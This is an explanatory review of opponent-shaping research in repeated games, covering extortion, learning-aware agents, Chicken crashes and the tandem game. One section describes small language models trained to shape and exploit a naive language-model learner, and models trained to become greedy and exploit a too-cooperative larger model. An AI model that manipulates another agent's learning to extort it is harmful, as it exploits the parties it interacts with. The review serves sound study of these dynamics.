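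Naive agents that played with a COALA-PG agent did more of the cleaning than it did and zapped it less often. The river was cleaner, more apples grew, and the naive agents earned more than they did with shapers trained by the baseline methods. This resembles extortion in the loose sense, because the naive agent does more of the work and still benefits. But the work was split more evenly than with the baseline methods, and the study gives no mutual-defection payoff from which to calculate an extortion factor.

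SHAPER and COALA-PG, like the agents in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), choose their moves from their own record of play. But Lee and colleagues point out that researchers have to retrain both for each game. The results for these two methods show that similar training can produce exploitation in several games, but not that a trained shaper can use in one game what it learned in another. DUOS keeps its learned update rule separate from the policy it trains. Lee and colleagues also took the rule learned in the prisoner's dilemma and tried it, without retraining, in Chicken and one other game.

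### Language models as shapers and targets

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used language models for both players. They trained gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, with a method called ShapeLLM, which uses text in place of SHAPER's internal state. The shaper's prompt describes the payoffs, gives both players' last moves and lists how often each outcome has occurred across all episodes so far. The naive learner's prompt leaves out the running count. Each model replies with a single token, the smallest unit of text it produces, such as "C" or "D", and loses points for any other reply.

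Each trial had five episodes of 20 rounds, with five games running in parallel. The naive learner updated its weights after every episode. The shaper updated only after the whole trial, to increase its total return, so its training accounted for how the learner had changed. Both used PPO. The table shows average payoffs per round after training, over five runs with different random seeds (ten for two naive learners in Chicken).

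| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. These payoffs limit how much a shaper can gain by extortion. If the target always cooperates and the shaper cooperates in a share x₁ of rounds, the target averages 3x₁ and the shaper averages 4 − x₁. An extortioner has to leave its target with at least the mutual-defection payoff of 1, so x₁ must be at least one third and the shaper can average at most 11/3, or about 3.67.

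ShapeLLM's shaper earned 3.96 and left its target with 0.10, so it went beyond extortion. The scores imply that the target cooperated in nearly every round and the shaper in only about 3%. The shaper cut its own cooperation sharply at the start of training, held it at a level that kept the target cooperating, and then slowly lowered it to almost zero.

The target could have earned at least 1 by always defecting, so it had not learned a good reply, probably because it had almost stopped trying defection. Each of its updates drew on 100 rounds, and by the end most of those batches probably contained little or no defection. Exploration also seemed poor in a rerun with the two actions listed in reverse order, where both models began by cooperating about 99% of the time. In some of these runs, their policies did not change until Garcia Segura and colleagues added a bonus for more varied play.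 The target's weakness may therefore be due as much to poor exploration as to the shaper's skill.

The result was fairly robust to other changes. When the target's initial rate of cooperation was about 75%, 50% or 25%, the shaper still averaged at least 3.95. When the prompt presented the payoffs as a table, the shaper earned less, at 3.50, and the target got 0.53, still well below the mutual-defection payoff.

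In Chicken, by contrast, the payoffs are 2 each if both players swerve, −5 each if they crash, and, if only one swerves, 1 for that player and 3 for the other. Against a shaper that goes straight, the target does best by swerving, and it learned to do so. The shaper adopted an aggressive policy early in training and so got its best outcome. Two naive learners also ended with one going straight and the other swerving, but which one swerved varied between runs. In Lu and colleagues' version, naive learners both swerved, probably because a crash was so much worse. With ShapeLLM's payoffs, going straight is the better choice if the co-player does so less than about 14% of the time, compared with 1% in that version.

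In matching pennies, the shaper won more than 99% of rounds, so it could predict the target's next move almost perfectly. This may be partly because the target learned slowly. Two naive learners settled into predictable play at the usual learning rate, so Garcia Segura and colleagues cut the rate to a tenth of that and used the same slower learner as the shaper's target.

They also checked whether the shaper won only because its prompt contained more information. They gave one of two naive learners a count of the outcomes in the current episode, and the pair still ended in mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. In Chicken, the learner with the count won in 80% of runs at first, but lost every time when different action labels changed its co-player's initial behaviour. These tests rule out the within-episode count as the explanation, but they don't show whether the shaper's advantage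 came from remembering earlier episodes or from training on the return of a whole trial, because the full shaper had both.

The ShapeLLM results may not carry over to language models in use. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested one small model on two-action games, with no conversation between the players. They evaluated each shaper with the target it had trained alongside, so the scores do not show how it would do against an unfamiliar one. The target also kept updating its weights from its games with the shaper, whereas many deployed models have fixed weights during use and can adapt only through in-context learning. A shaper would need to influence those models in a different way.

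### Cooperative uses of the same training

ShapeLLM can also lead a target to outcomes that benefit both players. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag, but a hunter who hunts stag alone gets nothing, so hunting hare is safer. Naive pairs averaged 1.30 because 90% of runs ended with both hunting hare. With a shaper, every run ended with both hunting stag, and each player got about 3.96.

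Garcia Segura and colleagues also raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 3 to 6 and left the target's payoffs unchanged. The shaper then led the target into mutual cooperation, earning 5.88 while the target earned 2.86. They considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, but this created an equilibrium in which the shaper cooperates and the target defects. A shaper that values the target's payoff as much as its own has less reason to punish the target for defecting.

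Language models can learn to exploit others without opponent shaping. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* applied ordinary reinforcement learning to pairs of open models in three games, one of which let the players exchange messages before dividing a set of coins. The models became greedy in all three. They could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that was too cooperative when run with little reasoning. High scores against a cooperative language model therefore do not show that an agent has learned to shape its opponents.

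By contrast, agents trained with Advantage Alignment, which rewards an agent for helping co-players when its own recent results have been good, cooperated with cooperative partners and punished greedy ones. A naive agent trained against a fixed copy of one of these agents failed to exploit it and moved towards cooperation. The Advantage Alignment agents had trained against current and earlier versions of themselves, whereas ShapeLLM's shapers had trained against naive learners that they could exploit.

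## Why can two extortionate learners end up cooperating?

An extortioner profits because its co-player gives way. When two fixed extortioners meet, neither gives way, and neither gains anything. If their extortion factors are χ₁ and χ₂, player 1 enforces s₁ − P = χ₁(s₂ − P) and player 2 enforces s₂ − P = χ₂(s₁ − P). Substituting the second equation into the first gives

s₁ − P = χ₁χ₂(s₁ − P).

Because χ₁χ₂ is greater than 1, this holds only if s₁ = P, and then s₂ = P as well. On a plot of the two payoffs, the two lines cross only at the mutual-defection point, which is (−2, −2) here.

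An extortioner never cooperates after both players have defected, so once two extortioners defect in the same round, they both defect in every later round. Two copies of the earlier example with χ = 3, which cooperate with probabilities 0.8, 0.3, 0.5 and 0, take about six rounds on average to go from mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

When researchers let two extortionate agents keep learning against each other, they often end up cooperating. Each agent's policy rewards the other for cooperating more, so an agent that learns to increase its own payoff tends to cooperate more.

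### Why giving way pays

Take two copies of the simplest extortioner with χ = 3, which cooperates with probability p = 5/7 after the co-player cooperates and q = 0 after it defects. As before, r = p − q is a player's reciprocity and x is its long-run rate of cooperation. Player 1's payoff is

−2 + 2q₂ + (2r₂ − 1)x₁,

which is −2 + 3x₁/7 at the start. Player 1 would therefore gain by cooperating more often. Raising p₁ has no effect yet, because player 2 never cooperates and gives it nothing to reciprocate. Raising q₁ does work. A small increase raises player 1's payoff by 0.875 times that increase, and player 2's by three times as much. Player 2 faces the same incentive, so if both learn by gradient ascent, both begin to forgive defections.

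Leaving out discounting and treating the probabilities themselves as the parameters, the slopes of player 1's payoff are

- for p₁: (2r₂ − 1) · x₂/(1 − r₁r₂)
- for q₁: (2r₂ − 1) · (1 − x₂)/(1 − r₁r₂)

Both are positive as long as player 2's reciprocity exceeds one half. While cooperation is rare, q grows faster than p, so reciprocity falls. It rises again once both players cooperate more than half the time. If the two learners start out identical and take equal, very small steps, they follow this path:

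| Stage | p | q | Reciprocity | Rate of cooperation | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 0% | −2 |
| Halfway | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 50% | −1.5 |
| End | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 100% | −1 |

The learners' final policy is a generous zero-determinant strategy with χ = 3. It has the same extortion factor as their initial policy, but its baseline has moved from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

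Greedier extortioners might not reach full cooperation. The dip in reciprocity is deeper when reciprocity starts lower, and if reciprocity falls to one half, neither player gains by cooperating more. In this calculation, pairs with χ below about 4.6 reach full cooperation. A pair with χ = 7 stalls when each player cooperates in 24% of rounds. A different encoding of the policies would change the χ threshold.

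Hilbe and colleagues found the same start and end points in a model of evolving populations. In a large population of extortioners, each earns only P from the others, so a mutant with a higher baseline does better than the rest by cooperating with them. The baseline then rises until it reaches R, the payoff for mutual cooperation, while χ stays constant. In their simulations, banning strategies close to extortion lowered the average payoff at every population size. Cooperative strategies have no advantage among unconditional defectors, but extortioners score the same as defectors and can spread by chance, after which cooperating earns more than defecting.

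The result reverses in a population of two, which evolves towards the lowest payoff. With only one rival, a strategy spreads by outscoring that rival, and an extortioner never scores less than its co-player. The learners in this section resemble the large population in that each tries to raise its own payoff, whether or not it outscores the other.

In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson suggest that two players who both know about zero-determinant strategies could instead cooperate by agreeing to fix each other's scores at R. Neither could then gain by defecting, since neither controls its own score. This requires negotiation, whereas gradient learning can lead to cooperation without it if both learners reciprocate enough.

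### Why naive learners help shapers cooperate

Meulemans and colleagues took memory-one agents that had learned to extort naive learners and trained two of them against each other, using 32 random seeds. Both policies became cooperative, and the same happened when an agent trained against itself. (Their payoffs are the standard ones plus 2, so mutual defection pays 0 and mutual cooperation pays 1.)

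While training against each other, the agents followed their ordinary gradients, as naive learners would. They took account of the co-player's learning only in their gradients against naive learners. The experiment therefore shows what happens when two agents with extortionate policies go on to learn in the ordinary way, but not what happens when both keep trying to steer each other's learning, as LOLA agents that look many steps ahead do.

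Meulemans and colleagues also trained learning-aware agents in groups. In mixed groups, each learning-aware agent's update was a weighted average of two gradients, one from playing naive learners and one from playing another learning-aware agent. The learning-aware agents in these groups learned to cooperate with each other. In groups with only learning-aware agents, they kept defecting against each other.

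The two groups differ because learning-aware agents first learn reciprocity by playing against naive learners. The gradient from that play includes the effect of an agent's policy on what its opponent learns later, and it favours policies that reward cooperation. Play against another learning-aware agent provides only the ordinary gradient, which lacks this effect and leads from random starting policies to defection, just as it does for two naive learners. Once the learning-aware agents have policies that reward cooperation, their ordinary gradients against each other favour cooperation too.

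This also explains why mutual defection is not an equilibrium in the mixed group. Suppose that every learning-aware agent always defects. A naive learner that has not finished learning still cooperates sometimes. If an agent occasionally cooperates after a round in which it defected and the learner cooperated, the learner has a reason to cooperate more, and the agent gains. The change does not lower the agent's payoff against the other learning-aware agents, because they never cooperate and so such a round never occurs. When Meulemans and colleagues computed the gradient at unconditional defection, it was zero for every parameter except the probability of cooperating after the agent had defected and its co-player had cooperated.

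They then started agents at about 1% cooperation and trained them in the mixed group, with eight seeds. The agents quickly learned to shape naive learners, and later shifted abruptly to cooperating with each other. The probability of cooperating in the first round rose slowly because shaping a naive learner gives no reason to open with cooperation, so only encounters between learning-aware agents pushed it up.

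Mutual tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium of the mixed group either. Agents that started with tit-for-tat moved to policies that shape a naive learner faster, although they still cooperated fully with each other. Naive learners therefore continue to influence the agents' policies even after the agents have learned to cooperate.

The pattern also held for recurrent networks trained with COALA-PG. Four learning-aware agents met naive learners in 75% of their encounters and one another in the rest, with no labels showing which type of opponent they faced. The learning-aware agents cooperated with each other, but cooperation failed without the naive learners.

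Mixed training also worked in CleanUp-lite, the orchard and river game. COALA-PG agents shared the cleaning more evenly and kept the river cleaner than agents trained with the baseline methods. They also froze each other less often than a COALA-PG agent and a naive one did in the earlier experiment. Meulemans and colleagues used only five seeds for each of these neural-network experiments.

### From naive partners to copies

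Lu and colleagues had already used naive learners in this way to train their shaper, M-FOS, to play against copies of itself. Because M-FOS is model-free, two M-FOS agents avoid the endless regress of each predicting the other's predictions. But the meta-game between them has many equilibria, and Lu and colleagues warn that the outcome of independent learning in it depends heavily on where the agents start.

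They therefore introduced a training schedule with one parameter, λ, the probability that an M-FOS agent's partner is a naive learner rather than another M-FOS agent. Training began with λ = 1, so the agents first learned how to exploit naive learners. λ then fell to 0, slowly enough for the agents to stay close to the best policy for the current mix of partners. The idea came partly from the tracing procedure, a game theory method for choosing among equilibria. In that procedure, players start from a shared expectation about how a rational player would act and repeatedly adjust to each other.

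By the end, M-FOS pairs averaged −1.01 per round in the prisoner's dilemma, almost the −1 of full cooperation. LOLA pairs averaged −1.09 in the same tournament. The M-FOS agents' final policies against each other were largely tit-for-tat.

Meulemans and colleagues' account explains why the schedule works. Early training produces policies that reward cooperation, and later training removes most of the inequality. No naive partners remained by the end of the schedule, so they were not needed to maintain cooperation in this case. Lu and colleagues did not report a run with λ = 0 from the start, so their result alone cannot show that naive partners were necessary at all. The groups without naive learners provide that comparison, though with a different kind of agent.

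M-FOS pairs also did well outside the prisoner's dilemma. In the Coin Game they averaged 20.56, compared with 4.25 for two naive learners. In Chicken they averaged −0.01, so they almost never crashed. An agent can exploit a naive learner in Chicken without ever rewarding it, so the explanation for the prisoner's dilemma does not directly apply there.

### Agents that adapt within a single game

The experiments described so far separate naive learners, which update after every episode, from shapers, which update much less often. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues removed this separation in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (February 2026). Their agents are recurrent networks that choose each move based on the full history of the current game. They play the prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds, with the same payoffs as in the experiments of Meulemans and colleagues. Half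 of an agent's games are against another learning agent, and half are against fixed memory-one strategies whose five probabilities are drawn at random. Agents are not told which kind of co-player they face.

Weis and colleagues trained the agents with two methods. The first, A2C, is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that treats the co-player as part of the environment. In the second, their own Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), a network learns to predict the moves and rewards in the players' games. Each round, a PPI agent uses the network to simulate the 15 rounds that would follow each possible move, then shifts its choice towards the move with the higher simulated return. The researchers then retrain the network on the resulting games. Neither method contains a rule for shaping a co-player's learning, but with both, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other on average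 over ten seeds.

To find out why, the researchers built up the result in stages.

1. They trained a PPI agent against random memory-one strategies only. It learned to work out its co-player's strategy during the game and move to the best response. This is in-context learning, since the network's weights do not change during a game.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to exploit the frozen agent's adaptation, drawing it into cooperating on unequal terms.
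3. They trained two of these extortionate agents against each other. Within a game, each agent's play pushed the other towards cooperation. Their weight updates then reinforced the cooperative play, and over many games both policies became cooperative.

In the full experiment, each learning agent adapts quickly within a game, which makes it open to extortion, and its weights change slowly between games, which lets it learn to extort others. Partway through training, the agents tried to extort each other at the start of a game and then cooperated more as the game went on. Against random strategies that did not resemble tit-for-tat, they mostly defected.

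The evidence for extortion in the second stage is weaker than for memory-one policies. Weis and colleagues infer it from the unequal split, without fitting an extortion factor. The PPI extortioner earned about 0.9, slightly below the mutual-cooperation payoff of 1. The A2C version earned about 1.25 against its own frozen target, but its play within a game was irregular, and the researchers suspect a more complicated adversarial strategy.

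The third stage was also less reliable with A2C. Pairs of A2C extortioners first moved towards cooperation, but some later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the seed. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. A2C agents did cooperate in the full mixture, perhaps because the random strategies kept them adapting.

Two further experiments removed the need to infer who the co-player was, and both ended in mutual defection. In one, agents trained only against another learning agent, without any random strategies. For PPI, this also meant replacing the games used to pretrain the network, so either change could explain the defection. But A2C agents, which had no pretraining, also defected.

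The other experiment kept the random strategies but identified the co-player at the start of each game, giving the agent either the five probabilities of a memory-one strategy or a signal that it faced another learner. This test is more informative because the agents still met as many reciprocal strategies as before, so exposure to reciprocity cannot by itself explain why they had cooperated. An agent that knows it faces another learner can use a separate policy for that case. That policy doesn't have to adapt to the co-player during the game, so the co-player gains nothing by rewarding cooperation.

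Accidental moves might upset this kind of cooperation. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) studies agents that estimate each other's intentions when they sometimes take actions they did not intend. If one agent mistakes an accident for hostility and retaliates, the other correctly recognises the retaliation as hostile and responds in kind, which can turn cooperation into lasting conflict. Against tit-for-tat, the same errors cause only temporary disruption, because tit-for-tat has no beliefs that an accident could change. Unlike these agents, the networks of Weis and colleagues do not use explicit beliefs, so it is unclear whether they share this risk.

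### Unequal partners

Most of these experiments pair agents of the same kind, with equal payoffs and equal learning speeds. If the agents differed, one might be able to keep extorting the other.

Unequal skill did not lead to unequal payoffs in the one direct test by Meulemans and colleagues. They trained COALA-PG agents against agents that used the M-FOS gradient rule, which is worse at shaping in this setting. Both kinds also played against naive learners. The COALA-PG agents averaged 0.850 and the M-FOS agents 0.853, where full cooperation would give 1. Since groups of M-FOS agents and naive learners had ended in defection, one capable shaper was enough to bring about cooperation, and it earned no more than the weaker one. However, both kinds of agent used the same network and updated at the same slow pace.

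A difference in learning speed is more dangerous. If one of the two extortioners in the worked example hardly changed while the other learned, the faster learner would in effect face a fixed extortioner and would learn to accept its terms. LOLA was in a similar position against M-FOS, because LOLA updated after every episode and started afresh in each meta-episode, while M-FOS could practise against LOLA's whole course of learning many times. But the slower learner's advantage does not guarantee exploitation, since M-FOS exploited LOLA when trained with the genetic algorithm but not with PPO.

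Meulemans and colleagues decided against pairing COALA-PG with LOLA because the comparison would be unfair. COALA-PG would observe LOLA's learning, but LOLA would never observe COALA-PG's slower updates. They expected COALA-PG to extort LOLA as it extorts naive learners, but they did not test this.

The payoffs matter too. Meulemans et al. and Weis et al. used payoffs where S + T is greater than 2P, the condition for extortion to get an unconditional defector to cooperate. Neither group tested payoffs that fail this condition. They also gave both players the same payoffs, so their results don't show whether a shaper with less to lose from mutual defection could hold out for better terms.

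The closest evidence on unequal power comes from people. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* describes a repeated social dilemma in which one member of each group could replace a partner. Of the 29 players with this power, 13 behaved extortionately. They cooperated in 37.1% of rounds and their partners in 59.2%, whereas in the other groups both sides cooperated in 51.9%. The extortioners averaged 27.1 cents and their partners 16.1, while the powerful players who did not extort averaged 22.1. Because players chose whether to extort, these differences may partly reflect the kind of people who made each choice. Unlike the symmetric learning agents, the extortioners did not respond to their partners' greater cooperation by offering equal terms.

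## When does mutual extortion leave both learners worse off?

In the prisoner's dilemma, two extortioners that refuse to give way both end up with the mutual-defection payoff. Two naive learners usually earn the same, so attempting extortion leaves the pair no worse off than ordinary learning. In some other games, it leaves them much worse off. Lu and colleagues found that two naive learners in Chicken average about 0 per round, while two LOLA agents average −85.96.

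In most experiments, the agents either jump to a bad outcome in one update or settle at one gradually. The experiments rarely show escalation, in which each agent answers a threat with a larger one. Some studies report only the final outcome.

### How LOLA agents crash in Chicken

The behaviour that helps LOLA succeed against a naive learner in Chicken is disastrous against another LOLA agent. The table gives the average payoffs per round that Lu and colleagues report.

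| Pairing | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA and naive | 0.94 | −0.97 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −85.96 | −85.96 |

A single round of the game is enough to see why. Let a be the probability that player 1 goes straight and b the probability that player 2 does. Going straight alone pays 1, swerving alone pays −1 and a crash costs each player 100, so the expected payoffs are

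- V₁ = a − b − 100ab
- V₂ = b − a − 100ab

The slope of V₁ in a is 1 − 100b, so a naive learner swerves more often unless b is below 1%. LOLA adds its shaping term, which is η times the product of two rates. V₁ changes with b at the rate −(1 + 100a), because player 1 loses when player 2 goes straight more often. Player 2's own slope is 1 − 100a, which changes with a at the rate −100, because player 2 has more reason to swerve when player 1 goes straight. Both rates are negative, so their product is positive, and player 1's update becomes

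1 − 100b + 100η(1 + 100a).

If the two agents are identical, a = b and the update is 1 + 100η + 100a(100η − 1). When η is at least 0.01, this is positive for every a. Each agent then goes straight more often even if the other is certain to go straight, because it predicts that the other is about to back down.

The agents of Lu and colleagues adjust log-odds, which an S-shaped function turns into probabilities, so the threshold of 0.01 does not apply exactly. But the same thing happens at their step size of 1. Suppose η is also 1 and both agents start by going straight half the time. A naive learner would lower its log-odds by 12.25 and almost always swerve from then on. For a LOLA agent, the shaping term adds 79.7, so its log-odds rise by 67.4 and it goes straight with near certainty. The S-shaped function is almost flat at that point, so the agents have almost no gradient to move them away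 from crashing.

Lu and colleagues drew the starting log-odds from a standard normal distribution. By the same calculation, both agents go straight after one update in about 87% of pairs that start this way. In nearly all the others, one agent swerves and the other doesn't. The average payoff would therefore be about −87, close to the −85.96 they reported. They also say that LOLA goes straight after a single update against most random policies, so the crash happens without a series of growing threats before it.

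### How much of the crash comes from the approximation

How much both learners lose depends on LOLA's first-order approximation, which assumes that the current slope holds over the co-player's whole predicted step. In the example that starts at 50%, the approximation gives player 1 a gain of 156 from player 2's next step, but player 1 would gain only 25.5 even if player 2 stopped going straight altogether.

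*COLA* compared the two versions of LOLA on the same payoffs. The exact version calculates the payoff after the predicted step, while the first-order version approximates it. At high look-ahead rates, pairs using the first-order version crashed and pairs using the exact version swerved. Chicken was the only game tested in which the two versions behaved differently. Lu and colleagues write their update in the exact form, but their result looks like that of the first-order version.

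*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* found the same difference in a milder Chicken game, where both players get −30 if they crash and 30 if they both swerve, and a player who goes straight alone gets 40 while the other gets 0. The agents could simulate each other before moving. With a large η, pairs of first-order LOLA agents both went straight, but pairs of exact LOLA agents did not. At intermediate values of η, the exact LOLA pairs most often both swerved. These results come from the policies after 1,000 updates, so they don't show how the agents got there.

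Mutual shaping can avoid a crash. Pairs of M-FOS agents almost never crash. Lee and colleagues also trained a version of DUOS, their learned update rule, only against itself, without naive learners or fixed strategies. In Chicken, the two copies learned to swerve. Both used the same rule, which cannot raise its average payoff by exploiting its own copy, so the result is weaker evidence about agents that train separately for different owners. The language-model shaper of Garcia Segura and colleagues faced a naive learner that gave way, so that experiment does not show what two such shapers would do.

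### Looking too many steps ahead

LOLA pairs usually cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma when each agent looks one learning step ahead. Meulemans and colleagues varied the number of steps, using exact payoffs and 64 random seeds. Pairs cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead but earned low payoffs when they looked many steps ahead.

The two LOLA agents' low payoffs could have meant that both had learned to defect unconditionally. To check, Meulemans and colleagues froze a policy from the end of training with 20 look-ahead steps and trained a new naive learner against it. A naive learner learns to defect against an unconditional defector, but this one learned to cooperate on unequal terms. The frozen policy was therefore extortionate, and the LOLA agents had done badly because each was trying to extort the other.

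Their explanation is that a LOLA agent starts its simulation from the other agent's current policy. After one or two simulated steps, the simulated co-player still plays much like the real one, so the agent is in effect learning against another extortioner. Its ordinary gradient then points towards more cooperation, as it did for the two extortioners with χ = 3 in the previous section.

After 20 steps, the simulated co-player has moved much further towards giving in. If it cooperates fully, an extortioner with χ = 3 earns −0.71, better than the −1 from mutual cooperation. Forgiving defections brings no benefit, because the simulated co-player no longer defects. The agent therefore has no incentive in the simulation to offer better terms. But the real co-player is running the same kind of simulation, so it never gives in, and two fixed extortioners earn −2 each.

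Meulemans and colleagues improved results for these pairs by adding back the ordinary gradient, multiplied by an adjustable weight λ. This gradient measures how a change in the agent's policy would affect its payoff against the co-player's current policy. Including it restores the incentive to cooperate with another extortioner. Groups without naive learners had the opposite problem, because their agents had the ordinary gradient but had never learned to reward cooperation.

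A large η has a similar effect to a long look-ahead because the agent assumes that its co-player will make a large update. In the prisoner's dilemma of *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, mutual cooperation yields 30 and mutual defection yields 10. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged 29.8 with η = 3 but 23.9 with η = 30. Cooperation was less reliable at the higher η but was still the most common outcome.

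Neither experiment shows agents responding to each other with increasingly harsh terms. The test with the naive learner shows what the LOLA agents had learned by the end of training. The LOLA agents' loss is also limited in this game because either agent can secure the mutual-defection payoff by always defecting.

### Arrogance in the tandem game

The tandem game, from *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, shows what LOLA's arrogance can cost when each agent expects the other to yield. Two riders sit on a tandem bicycle facing opposite directions and push on the pedals with forces x and y. The bicycle moves smoothly only if one rider pedals backwards to match the other, but both find it easier to pedal forwards. Their payoffs are

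- V₁ = 2x − (x + y)²
- V₂ = 2y − (x + y)²

With s = x + y, the riders' joint welfare is 2s − 2s², which peaks at 0.5 when s = 0.5. A naive learner's slope is 2 − 2s, so two naive learners stop at s = 1. This is twice the value that maximizes joint welfare, and their joint welfare there is 0.

LOLA agents push harder still. Player 1 predicts that player 2's next step will be 2η(1 − s). Each unit that player 1 adds to x lowers this predicted step by 2η, so player 1 expects s to rise by only 1 − 2η. With η = 0.1, it expects player 2 to absorb a fifth of any extra push. Player 2 makes the same calculation, and the pair settles where

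s = (1 − 2η + 4η²) / (1 − 2η)².

| η | Final value of s | Joint welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.31 | −0.82 |
| 0.2 | 2.11 | −4.69 |
| 0.3 | 4.75 | −35.63 |

At η = 0.1, each agent predicts that the other's next step will lower s from 1.31 to 1.25. Neither takes that step, because each expects the other to yield. As η approaches 0.5, each agent expects the other to yield by the full amount of any extra push, and s grows without limit.

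The agents reach this point gradually. If they start at s = 0 with η and the step size both at 0.1, their first five updates bring s to 0.34, 0.59, 0.77, 0.91 and 1.01. Naive learners would never go past 1 from the same start, while LOLA agents continue to 1.31. Each increase is smaller than the last, so the agents drift towards a bad resting point rather than escalating.

First-order LOLA can cause escalation in this game. With η and the step size both at 0.3, its formula raises s by 0.48 + 0.24s with each pair of updates. Starting from zero, the increases are 0.48, 0.60, 0.74 and so on, growing each time. Naive learners with the same step size would settle at s = 1, so the escalation comes from the attempt to shape the other agent. *COLA* found that LOLA diverged in experiments with a look-ahead rate of 1.0, but this is weaker evidence of escalation because steps of that size would make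 naive learners diverge too.

In *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, retaliation also escalates step by step, but it is set off by accidents rather than extortion. The agents estimate the probability p that mutual cooperation lasts another round, so the probability that it lasts h rounds is pʰ. Each retaliation lowers the other agent's estimate of p, and small changes in p matter over a long horizon. If p falls from 0.95 to 0.90, the chance that cooperation lasts ten rounds falls from 60% to 35%.

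### Making the shaping term safer

One way to remove arrogance is to remove the shaping term. The resulting algorithm, LookAhead, still anticipates the co-player's next step but treats it as fixed rather than trying to influence it. In the tandem game, LookAhead agents stop at s = 1, as naive learners do. In the prisoner's dilemma, they mostly defect because they lack the shaping term that led LOLA to reciprocity.

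*Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* proposes a compromise, SOS, which multiplies the shaping term by a number p between 0 and 1. SOS recalculates p at every step and follows two rules:

- The whole update must point in broadly the same direction as LookAhead's. If the shaping term pulls the other way, SOS reduces p.
- When the ordinary gradients are small, p shrinks with the square of their size, so shaping fades as the agents approach a point where naive learners would stop.

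With these rules, SOS provably converges to stable resting points of naive learning if it starts close enough to one and takes small steps. In 300 runs of the tandem game at a learning rate of 0.1, SOS agents had an average loss of 0, compared with 4/9 for each LOLA agent. SOS also learned tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma about as well as LOLA did.

SOS still fails in Chicken. Its first rule compares the update with LookAhead, and LookAhead itself can point towards a crash. In the single-round game with a = b, LookAhead's slope is

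(1 − 100a)(1 − 100η).

The first factor is the naive learner's slope. When η exceeds 0.01, the second factor is negative and reverses the direction. LookAhead then predicts that the co-player will swerve enough to make going straight profitable. Since the co-player makes the same prediction, both move towards going straight, and the first rule does not prevent this. *COLA* reports that SOS crashed at high look-ahead rates, and *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* found the same for first-order SOS with a large η.

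The COLA method addresses LOLA's false assumption that its co-player is naive. A LOLA agent could instead assume that its co-player uses LOLA, or that its co-player assumes it is facing a LOLA agent, and so on. The updates produced by this sequence of assumptions may not converge. At a look-ahead rate of 1 in the tandem game, the order-n update is 2ⁿ⁺² − 2(1 + s), so its first term doubles with each additional level of reasoning.

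COLA avoids the sequence by looking directly for two updates that fit together. If f₁ and f₂ are the players' updates and α is both the look-ahead rate and the step size, they must satisfy

- f₁ = α∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂)
- f₂ = α∇₂V₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂)

Each player then responds to the update the other actually makes. COLA trains two neural networks to minimize the difference between the two sides of these equations.

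Correct predictions reduce arrogance but do not remove it. In the tandem game with a rate of 0.1, one exact solution to the equations settles at s = 1.17, with a joint welfare of −0.40. The loss is about half of LOLA's, but naive learners would still do better. *COLA* proves that no linear solution can preserve more than one of the points where naive learners would stop. Each player still has a reason to push harder if it correctly expects the other to yield a little, so LOLA's wrong model of the co-player, which earlier work blamed for its failure in this game, cannot be the whole explanation.

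COLA agents swerve in Chicken at high look-ahead rates, but consistent predictions may not be the reason. At a rate of 0.5, SOS crashed, while fourth-order LOLA, which takes the chain of assumptions four levels deep, swerved even though its predictions were much less consistent. The paper's measure of inconsistency was 4,320 for fourth-order LOLA and 475 for SOS. COLA's networks also had more trouble finding consistent updates in Chicken at rates of 0.05 and 0.1 than at 0.5 or 1.

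### Choosing which learner to deploy

Even if a safer algorithm exists, the people who deploy learning agents may not want to use it. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* treats the choice of algorithm as a game between these people, whom it calls principals. Each submits a learner and receives the payoff it earns.

In the tandem game, the choice between SOS and LOLA is a prisoner's dilemma. Two SOS agents do better than two LOLA agents, but a principal does better by choosing LOLA whichever algorithm the other chooses. In experiments with a rate of 0.1 and 100 runs for each pairing, LOLA exploited SOS. Under their update rules, SOS stops only at s = 1 and LOLA only at s = 1.31, so a mixed pair never settles. LOLA keeps increasing its force while SOS keeps reducing its own to compensate, which steadily shifts payoff from SOS to LOLA. If both principals choose LOLA,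 neither agent retreats, and both principals do worse than if they had both chosen SOS.

Principals can also choose η. The table gives average payoffs in Chicken for pairs of exact LOLA agents after 1,000 updates, from 100 runs per pairing. Each entry is the row agent's payoff.

| Own η | Against η = 1 | Against η = 3 | Against η = 10 | Against η = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5 | 9.8 | 40.0 | 39.6 |
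| 3 | 33.0 | 21.2 | 39.4 | 38.8 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.9 | 9.8 |
| 30 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 29.4 | 19.7 |

In every column, η = 3 is either the best choice or too close to the best for the experiment to tell them apart. An agent with a smaller η influences its co-player less. An agent with a much larger η assumes that its co-player will continue far along its current gradient, which is a poor prediction when the co-player is also shaping. Agents therefore have no incentive to keep raising η indefinitely.

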